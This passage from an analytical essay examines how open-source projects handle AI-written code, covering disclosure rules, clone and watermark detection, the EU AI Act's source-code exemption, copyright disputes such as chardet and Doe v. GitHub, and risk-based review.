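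Projects that ban AI-generated code have a harder problem, because an honest disclosure leads to rejection. The browser engine Servo doesn't accept content generated by language models. QEMU, which runs software built for one kind of computer on another, declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The game engine Fyrox rejects pull requests that its maintainers suspect are AI-generated. Open Source Says No quotes all three rules, but none of the quoted passages explains how maintainers should judge whether a contribution is AI-generated.

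Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions in the policies they studied. Closing the pull request accounts for 91 of them, banning or blocking the user for 39, and refusing fully autonomous agents for 26. They sorted the measures into ten types, none of which is running a style detector. One project revised its policy with the note "attempt to enhance AI contribution detection", but the note doesn't include a method.

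A maintainer who acts on suspicion is still detecting AI by style, with error rates nobody has measured. Mistaken bans do the most harm, and contributors may have no way to prove they wrote the code. Vitest, a testing tool for JavaScript, uses a gentler check. Its maintainers label a submission "maybe automated" if it seems to involve no human, and the submission closes after three days unless a person replies. An agent could write the reply too, but an honest contributor can clear up a mistake in a minute.

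### Is disclosure worth having?

Kernel developers argued about this in July 2026, when Jeff Layton proposed dropping the trailer altogether. He gave three reasons in a message that Laurent Pinchart (2026) quotes and answers: not everyone followed the rule, naming products gave their makers free advertising, and nobody had explained what the information was for.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, answered the last point on the mailing list, saying that the tag shows a patch needs a different kind of review from one that only a person worked on (Greg KH, 2026). If a contributor seemed to be hiding AI use, he would ask for proper attribution, "and if they lie, well, that's on them". Pinchart also uses the information to set a patch's priority, but doesn't need it in the form of a tag.

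The kernel project settled the advertising complaint by replacing the model's name with "LLM". Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), had another reason for dropping the name, because some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model did, for example "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and found it easy to teach an agent to write this. Reviewers would learn more from this than from a product name or "LLM" alone.

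Vlastimil Babka raised the more serious objection that a rule bringing extra scrutiny to disclosed code punishes only those who disclose, because others can deny using AI and nobody can definitively prove that they did. He thought this had probably already happened among the kernel's memory management developers. Pinchart replied that lying carries a penalty too, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will hold anyone they catch lying to a higher standard.

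The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Let d be what disclosure costs the contributor, q the chance that maintainers catch a contributor who hides AI use, and L the resulting loss of trust. A contributor who cares only about these costs will disclose if

$$d<qL$$

If disclosure adds one day of review and being caught sets a contributor back the equivalent of 30 days, the chance of being caught, q, has to exceed about 3% for disclosure to be the better choice. Babka argues that q is very low, while Pinchart argues that the loss from being caught, L, is large. Pinchart admits not knowing which penalty is bigger, but hopes that most people who know the rule will follow it anyway. Light edits lower q further. L also matters less to someone who plans to contribute only once, and maintainers have no track record by which to judge that person's statement.

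A project that wants honest records can keep the penalty for disclosing AI use low. Electron's policy states that disclosure "is not used to police tool usage". Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to choose between human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, and promises not to punish anyone over the unclear boundary between the last two. A ban raises the penalty, because a contributor who discloses AI use loses the whole submission.

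Red Hat, which sells products based on open-source software, gives a different reason for marking AI contributions. It argues that presenting substantial AI output as purely one's own work is misleading. This argument applies even when the code is excellent and the review would be the same either way. Trivial uses, such as letting a tool complete a variable name, wouldn't need a mark.

Sean McArthur, an open-source developer who blogs as seanmonstar, takes the opposite view. In *AI disclosures provide no value* (2026), McArthur argues that AI output is easy to recognise by its style and excessive length, so a "Generated with Claude" note adds nothing. Such code may still be worth merging. McArthur trusts a contributor's previous good work more than how impressive a submission looks, and doesn't care who wrote the code if the difference isn't visible.

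The claim that AI output is easy to recognise is the weaker part of this argument, because McArthur can't count the AI-written code that went unnoticed. McArthur's lack of concern about such code doesn't depend on recognising it, and is reasonable if the only aim is to judge quality. It is less convincing for problems that a reviewer can't see in the code, such as a flaw that needs a different kind of testing. Relying on reputation also puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

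Other developers don't disclose that they used AI because they see it as an ordinary tool. According to Hora and Robbes, the database project ClickHouse compares AI to a keyboard or an operating system and lets contributors decide whether to mention using it.

A few policies go further and forbid notes about AI tools. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that any project can adopt, lets contributors use whatever tools they like in private. They must test and understand every part of a submission and affirm that they wrote it themselves. Maintainers may close a submission that contains a note about AI tools. For closing any other submission, "suspicion is enough", and the template includes an advance apology for mistakes.

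Requiring people to understand their code is sensible, but the ban on notes is harder to defend. Someone may have a model write a function, rename the variables, and fully understand the result. They can't truthfully affirm that they wrote it, and the ban stops them from disclosing the AI's role. The project gives up the only direct evidence it might have had, so maintainers have to judge by style.

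### Matching code against a provider's logs

If the contributor discloses nothing, the assistant's provider may still have the original function in its logs and could search them for a match, as Krishna and colleagues proposed for prose. Whether the search would still find a match after light edits depends on how it measures similarity.

Researchers who look for duplicated code, known as clones, divide it into four types. Most of the edits to `load_prices` fit the scheme neatly:

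| Type of clone | What differs | Matching edits to `load_prices` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comments, spacing and layout | Deleting comments, most formatting |
| 2 | Also names, data types and fixed values | Renaming, new constant and error message |
| 3 | Also some added, removed or changed statements | Adding logging |
| 4 | The code does the same job but looks different | Rewriting by another model |

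The light edits all fall within the first three types. Teachers' plagiarism detectors already ignore the differences in types 1 and 2, and the new logging line would interrupt a match in only one place. Matching therefore withstands the contributor's edits much better than style detection or most watermarks.

Similarity checking can still fail against a determined evader. Sağlam and Schmid describe an earlier attack that repeatedly inserted useless statements into a copied program. The plagiarism detectors JPlag and Moss then calculated a lower similarity between the copy and the original than the average for unrelated student programs. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) also distinguishes superficial changes, which these tools resist, from systematic transformation, which can defeat them.

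Newer detectors also try to recognise type 4 clones. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, tested 14 of them on three standard datasets, before and after rewriting the code with 51 rules that preserve its behaviour. Some rules rename variables, while others rearrange conditions or swap one kind of loop for another. Excluding detectors that only prompt a language model, 25 combinations of detector and dataset had an F1 above 90% on the original code. Applying all the rules together lowered F1 by at least 10 percentage points in 21 of those 25.

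That is far more rewriting than a light edit, so the result doesn't mean that a few renames would hide the contributor's function. The size of the loss didn't depend only on the number of edits, and two ways of making the same kind of change could cause different mistakes. After the rewriting, some detectors still ranked true clones above other pairs, so a lower threshold could recover part of the loss. Other detectors could no longer distinguish the two groups. A model rewriting a function might also replace one library function with another or change the algorithm, which none of the rules did.

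Better clone detection wouldn't necessarily give better evidence of origin. A perfect type 4 detector would match any two functions that do the same job, even if people wrote them independently. To trace code to a provider, the search has to match code despite light edits but still detect the choices that make one version distinctive.

A larger store makes chance matches more likely. Suppose a provider has stored a billion functions, and the search wrongly matches an unrelated pair once in 100 million comparisons. A human-written function would then get about ten false matches on average. Reducing that to one false match per hundred functions checked would require an error rate of one in 100 billion. The false matches would concentrate on common tasks such as reading a file of prices, while an unusual 300-line module might have none. Lowering the threshold to catch heavily rewritten code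 would add more false matches.

As with prose, even a correct match may not show which version came first. With code, this can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers often ask an assistant to fix or tidy their own code and it returns most of it unchanged. The provider would have to store the input as well as the output and check which parts were new. Even then, the code the developer pasted in might have come from another model.

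Keeping these records would worry many customers because they would contain confidential company code. Under Debian's resolution, for example, contributors are not to put private material into external AI services without authorisation. Searches by outsiders could also reveal that a company had used the assistant to write a particular piece of code. A provider could limit searches to official requests, but then the records would not help ordinary maintainers.

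As with watermarks, a maintainer might have to ask several providers, and none could tell whether the code came from a model running on the contributor's own computer.

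## What marking laws, licences and review rules need to know about authorship

Suppose the maintainer knew that a model had written every line of the contributor's function. A project that requires disclosure could then apply its rule. But the maintainer still wouldn't know whether the assistant's provider had to watermark the function, whether anyone owns the copyright in it, whether it copies another project's code, or how carefully someone should review it. Those questions depend on other facts, and light edits change few of them.

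### How the EU came to exempt source code

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that people can detect the output as AI-generated. The article doesn't mention software, but it could easily apply to programs because they consist of text.

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), a draft of a voluntary code on complying with the article, called AI-generated software code "a specific type of AI-generated text" and asked for advice on feasible ways to mark it. By March 2026 the question was no longer on the drafters' list of open issues. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) left the scope of definitions and exceptions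 to guidelines that the European Commission was writing in parallel.

The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May, exempted source code, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in an analysis published by Conventus Law. The final version of 20 July, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), kept the exemption.

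The Commission defines source code as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. The exemption also covers database queries, configuration files, software libraries and machine-readable specifications. The assistant's version of `load_prices` clearly falls under the exemption.

The Commission bases the exemption on the aim of Article 50(2), which is to help people recognise AI-generated content so that it doesn't mislead them or damage trust in information. It concludes that the article doesn't target content that is unrelated to this aim and that people aren't meant to perceive, interpret, verify or act on. The law firm William Fry says that, on this view, source code is a technical output that isn't aimed at people and can't mislead them.

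This reasoning doesn't fit open-source projects very well. Maintainers routinely interpret and verify source code, and a contributor can mislead them about who wrote it. The Commission's own definition of text, a sequence of characters that people can read and interpret, also covers a Python function. A stronger argument for the exemption would be that code leaves little room for a watermark, which is the kind of problem the first draft of the code of practice raised, but the Commission doesn't give that as its reason.

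The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively, could decide that "text" includes code. But Bird & Bird expect national authorities to follow the guidelines closely, so a provider that leaves code unmarked probably runs little risk for now. Fines for failing to mark covered content can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

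The marking duty has applied to new AI systems since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for older ones ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also lists source code as out of scope.

### Comments, documentation and short texts

The exemption can cover comments and other natural-language information that form an integral part of the source code, so the two comments in `load_prices` need no mark, even though they are ordinary English sentences.

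It is less clear whether the draft exemption covers separate documentation. Bird & Bird reads it as covering comments and docstrings, which are descriptions inside the code, but not README files, product descriptions or explanations that the same tool generates separately. William Fry draws a similar line but says the exact boundary is uncertain. On this reading, if the contributor asks the assistant for a function and an explanation of how it works, the provider may have to mark the explanation but not the function. If the contributor then copies only the function into the project, no required mark comes with it.

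README files also show a weakness in the definition. People usually write them in Markdown, a markup language that software turns into formatted pages. A literal reading of "markup language" could exempt a README and any essay that a chatbot formats with Markdown. The Commission can hardly have intended that, since it would exempt much of what chatbots write.

Another exemption covers technical output in business settings, including internal documentation. It requires that only a limited group of professionals within the organisations concerned will see the output, and that the company has safeguards against its use outside. Public documentation for an open-source project doesn't qualify.

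According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final code of practice, published on 10 June, requires watermarks in free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, reads the code as requiring watermarks in shorter texts too, but allowing them to be less reliable. A threshold makes sense because green-list watermarks are hard to detect in short passages. Many single functions, including `load_prices`, might therefore be too short for a reliable mark even if the EU dropped its exemption for source code.

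A maintainer might not be able to run the check in any case. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code of practice gives only specialists access to less reliable detection methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text.

### The provider already knows

The EU's marking duty depends on what a provider's system produced. The provider knows this when the system generates the output, so it doesn't need a style detector. A regulator can test compliance by prompting the system and checking the output for marks. Neither has to work out the origin of a file in a project.

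For types of content that Article 50(2) covers, mixing AI output with human work doesn't remove the provider's duty to mark the output. An AI tool that only corrects spelling or formatting is exempt, but one that substantially changes meaning or style is not. A user's later light edits can damage the mark but don't change whether the provider had to add it. Under the second draft of the code of practice, marks should survive typical changes such as paraphrasing and deleted characters.

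The mark also isn't meant to identify anyone. The Commission says the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A maintainer could learn from a mark that a certain company's system produced some text, but not who asked for it or whether that person understood it.

Providers can still choose to mark code. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code of practice by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Anthropic signed it and began watermarking output from its Claude models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). The law gives such companies a reason to build watermarking into their systems but doesn't require them to use it on source code.

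### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, covers images, video and audio from AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It doesn't cover text, so it doesn't cover source code.

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information. Unlike the EU's rules, they have no exemption for source code, and on a literal reading they could cover a coding assistant's output. They require visible labels on content from certain kinds of service, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. A plain Python file has no standard place for such metadata, so it is unclear how a provider would add the hidden label.

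The Chinese rules also let a user ask for content without a visible label if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep a log for at least six months. The rules forbid anyone to maliciously delete or hide labels, but if a label was in a code comment, its absence wouldn't show whether the contributor had deleted it maliciously or while tidying the code.

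### Does anyone own the function?

People arguing about AI-written code often confuse two copyright questions. One is whether a person contributed enough for copyright to exist, and the other is whether the code copies someone else's work. The answers are independent.

The US Copyright Office explained in a January 2025 report on AI that copyright protects what a human expressed. Prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to count as its author, even if the person spends a long time refining them. A person can own the parts they wrote, a creative selection or arrangement of AI output, or sufficiently creative changes to it. The Office decides case by case, and applicants for registration must disclose and exclude any AI-generated material that is more than trivial.

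The contributor's edits to `load_prices` almost certainly don't qualify for copyright. US copyright rules exclude names and short phrases, so replacing `prices` with `table` adds nothing that can be owned. A new error message and a different number of decimal places add very little. A style detector might well classify the edited function as human-written, but the contributor would have no better claim to it than before.

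A detector might also label a person's work as AI-written. Suppose a programmer writes an original 300-line module and asks a model to refactor it. The detector might flag the result because of its layout and naming, although the programmer's original expression largely survives. To decide what the programmer owns, a court would need to compare the drafts to see what the model changed. A log of the work could help with that comparison in a way that a probability of AI authorship could not.

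Ownership matters to open-source projects because their licences depend on copyright. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets people modify and share a program on condition that they distribute their versions under the same terms. If nobody owns the copyright in a function, a company could ignore that condition when copying the function alone, but not when copying the project's human-written parts. One AI-written function makes little difference to a large project, but if a model wrote almost all of a project, the licence might protect little of it.

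### The chardet dispute

A dispute in March 2026 raised both questions. Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text file's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim created it and released it under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for over a decade, rewrote the library with Claude Code and released it as version 7.0 under the MIT licence. That licence lets companies use the code in closed products as long as they keep the copyright notice.

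Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they knew the old code well and so this was not a "clean-room" rewrite. In a clean room, one group studies the original and writes a specification, and another group that has never seen the original writes the new program from that specification. Blanchard replied that a clean room is meant to avoid making a derivative work, and that there are other ways to show that a work is not derivative. The rewrite had started in an empty repository, with instructions to Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. Blanchard also ran the plagiarism detector JPlag, which found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and earlier ones.

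Nobody disputed that a model had written much of the new code, so an AI detector could not have helped settle the disagreement, which was about whether the new code derived from the old. The JPlag result is good evidence that the rewrite isn't a lightly rearranged copy of the old code's statements. It is weaker evidence that the new code didn't derive from the old in other ways, because US copyright can also protect a program's detailed structure, and JPlag doesn't measure everything a court might count as structure. The old code was public, so Claude may have learned from it during training, and is therefore a doubtful substitute for a team that has never seen the original.

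Pilgrim could lose the argument that the rewrite derives from the old code, and Blanchard might still not hold full copyright in the new version. The MIT licence lets people use what the licensor owns. Where Claude determined the code's expression, Blanchard may have had little to license, and people could use those parts without following even the MIT terms.

### Similarity scanners

A similarity scanner searches for matches between a piece of code and a collection of existing programs. Unlike an AI detector, it can give a maintainer a specific file to compare, often with its licence. For a claim of copying under US law, somebody still has to answer three questions:

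1. Did the code actually copy the earlier work, directly or through a model, or did two authors arrive at similar code independently?
2. Is the shared material protected? Courts commonly set aside ideas, standard techniques and forms that efficiency or compatibility dictates, then compare what is left.
3. Did a licence allow the copying, and did the person meet its conditions?

A scanner helps most with question 1, because a long and unusual match is hard to explain by chance. It can help with question 3 by reporting a licence, although the matched file might be a copy with the wrong licence. It helps very little with question 2. Many programmers would write `for line in f` and split each line at the commas, so a scanner could report a strong match for `load_prices` that has no legal importance. It can also miss copying from private code that isn't in its collection.

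Light edits don't undo copying. If the assistant reproduced a protected function and the contributor renamed its variables, the structure and most of the expression would still come from the original. Scanners that ignore names, like the plagiarism detectors used on student programs, can find such a copy. Scanning the code when the assistant produces it, before the contributor edits it, is better still.

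An AI detector's answer doesn't line up with either copyright question, even if the detector never makes a mistake about who produced the code:

| How the code came about | Correct verdict | Did the contributor author it? | Does it copy another work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor writes it unaided | Human | Yes | No |
| The contributor copies a GPL function and renames the variables | Human | Hardly | Yes |
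| A model writes a new function and the contributor renames the variables | AI | Hardly | No |
| A model reproduces a GPL function almost exactly | AI | No | Yes |

Real style detectors would have particular trouble with the last case, because a person originally wrote the text that the model reproduced, and a classifier could reasonably find a human style in it. Of the four cases, only this one and the hand-copied GPL function should worry a maintainer about licensing, and a detector might label both as human.

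### Doe v. GitHub

The best-known lawsuit about this problem began in 2022, when anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, many of which require copies to keep the author's name and copyright notice. They alleged that the coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the names and notices.

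The part of the case that reached the Ninth Circuit appeals court concerned Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice. On 16 September 2026, the court upheld the dismissal of the claim. Miller (2026) wrote for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the programmers had shown enough risk of injury to sue but had not described removal. By their own account, Copilot created new works without the notices rather than removing the notices from existing copies.

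The programmers also tried to argue that the defendants had violated the section through the code they fed into the models. The court refused to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had not given enough notice that they were pursuing it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The theory remains undecided in the Ninth Circuit.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) describes the lawsuit as an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability. The programmers also have a reasonable complaint, since a model that reproduces code without its notice can leave users unaware that any licence applies.

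Despite the ruling, a project that accepts a near-exact copy of someone's function without the required notice may still have a licensing problem. The court did not decide that Copilot's output never infringes copyright, or that users can ignore a licence when a model reproduces licensed code. The programmers' complaint also includes two breach-of-contract claims, which were not part of the appeal.

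Under Section 1202(b), liability can depend heavily on how the code was produced. A person who copies a file and deletes its copyright notice has removed the notice from a copy. By the programmers' account, Copilot did not do this. But a contributor who makes the ordinary light edit of deleting comments might delete a copyright notice that the assistant reproduced, and could then be the one who removed it. Liability would also depend on what the contributor knew, including whether the deletion would help to hide infringement. A saved copy of the assistant's original output could show that the notice had been there, whereas a style detector would be run only on the version without it.

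### Does AI-written code have more defects?

Knowing whether AI wrote the code seems most useful for review rules. If AI-written code fails more often, a project could save time by checking it more carefully than other code.

The results from Mao and colleagues and from Khosravani and Mockus were mixed, and the findings of other studies also differ. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 Python and Java samples from people and three models. The AI code was simpler, more repetitive and had fewer maintainability problems, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities.

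CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, reported a larger difference in December 2025. Across 470 open-source pull requests, it counted an average of 10.83 issues in those with signs of AI co-authorship and 6.45 in those without, a ratio of about 1.7. The company has an interest in finding problems with AI code, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of work. But some contributors in the "human" group may have used AI without leaving a sign. If their code had more issues than the rest of the group, the true difference would be larger than reported.

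Newer models may make fewer mistakes than the models in these studies, or different mistakes, so a fixed rule that AI-written code deserves twice the attention could go out of date within months.

Suppose AI-involved files do contain 1.7 times as many defects as human ones and make up 30% of all files. A maintainer who knew which files were AI-involved could find 42% of all defects by reviewing them. With a detector that catches 21.4% of AI-involved files and flags 1% of human ones, the maintainer would review 7.1% of all files and find at most 9.6% of the defects. A random 7.1% of files would contain 7.1% of the defects. Most of the benefit disappears because the detector misses so many AI-involved files.

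### Reviewing by authorship or by risk

Reviewers have long taken polished code as a sign that its author understood the problem. A model can produce polished code for someone who understands very little, so reviewers have to check things they could once take for granted. This is a better reason than a higher average defect rate to treat AI-written code differently, and it supports Kroah-Hartman's view that AI-assisted patches need a different kind of review.

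Models also make some mistakes that people rarely make. They sometimes import packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. A model that writes both a function and its tests can make the same mistake in both. The original `load_prices` rejects a quoted name that contains a comma. If a model didn't account for such names in the function, it could easily leave them out of the tests too, and every test would pass. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote both can look for cases that neither covers.

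The strongest argument for reviewing all code by one standard is that a defect does the same damage whoever wrote the code. A project can also put every submission through many of the checks that AI code needs. Software can confirm that each imported package exists and is on an approved list, and a reviewer can ask any contributor for a test with an unusual input. Contributors then have no reason to hide AI use to avoid these checks. One standard also still works if almost every submission involves AI, when a separate rule for AI-involved code would apply to nearly all of them anyway.

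One standard doesn't have to mean the same amount of review for every change. A project can decide by risk, looking at what the change could break, how easily someone could reverse it and how well tests cover it. Let r be the chance that a change contains a serious defect, H the harm the defect would do, s the chance that extra review would catch it, and c the cost of that review. Extra review is worthwhile if

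$$s\,r\,H>c$$

Suppose extra review takes two hours and would catch half of all serious defects, and a human-written change has a 2% chance of containing one. For a change to a log message, where a defect would cause 10 hours of lost work, extra review saves an average of 0.1 hours. For a change to the login system, where a defect would cause 1,000 hours of lost work, it saves an average of 10 hours. If AI authorship makes defects 1.7 times as likely, the savings rise to 0.17 and 17 hours. Extra review is therefore worthwhile for the login system but not for the log message, whoever wrote the change. Authorship affects the decision only where extra review of human code would save an average of between about 1.2 and 2 hours.

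These numbers are invented, and authorship would matter more often if the difference in defect rates were much larger. But the harm from a defect can easily vary a hundredfold between parts of a program, far more than the differences in defect rates that researchers have found between AI-written and human code.

The contributor's light edits also affect the two kinds of rule differently. Renaming the variables and deleting the comments could lower the detector's score without making the function any safer. Changing the rounding from two decimal places to four is also a small edit, but it could break an invoice. After all these edits, the function might get less scrutiny under a rule based on a detector's score. A rule based on risk would flag the new rounding but not the new names, provided someone had recognised that the prices feed into invoices.

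That proviso is the main weakness of judging by risk. Maintainers can misjudge which parts of a program matter, and a harmless-looking helper may turn out to affect security. They can reduce this problem by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the changes they judged low-risk. They can at least see the file, the tests and the change in behaviour, but usually not who or what wrote the code.

Judging submissions by risk doesn't reduce their number. A person with a coding agent can submit dozens of plausible changes in a day, and even a quick look at each takes a maintainer's time. A project can limit how many open submissions a new contributor may have, and ask for an explanation before reviewing a large one. These rules work without knowing whether a contributor used AI, and they also apply to people who submit a lot of poor code they wrote themselves.
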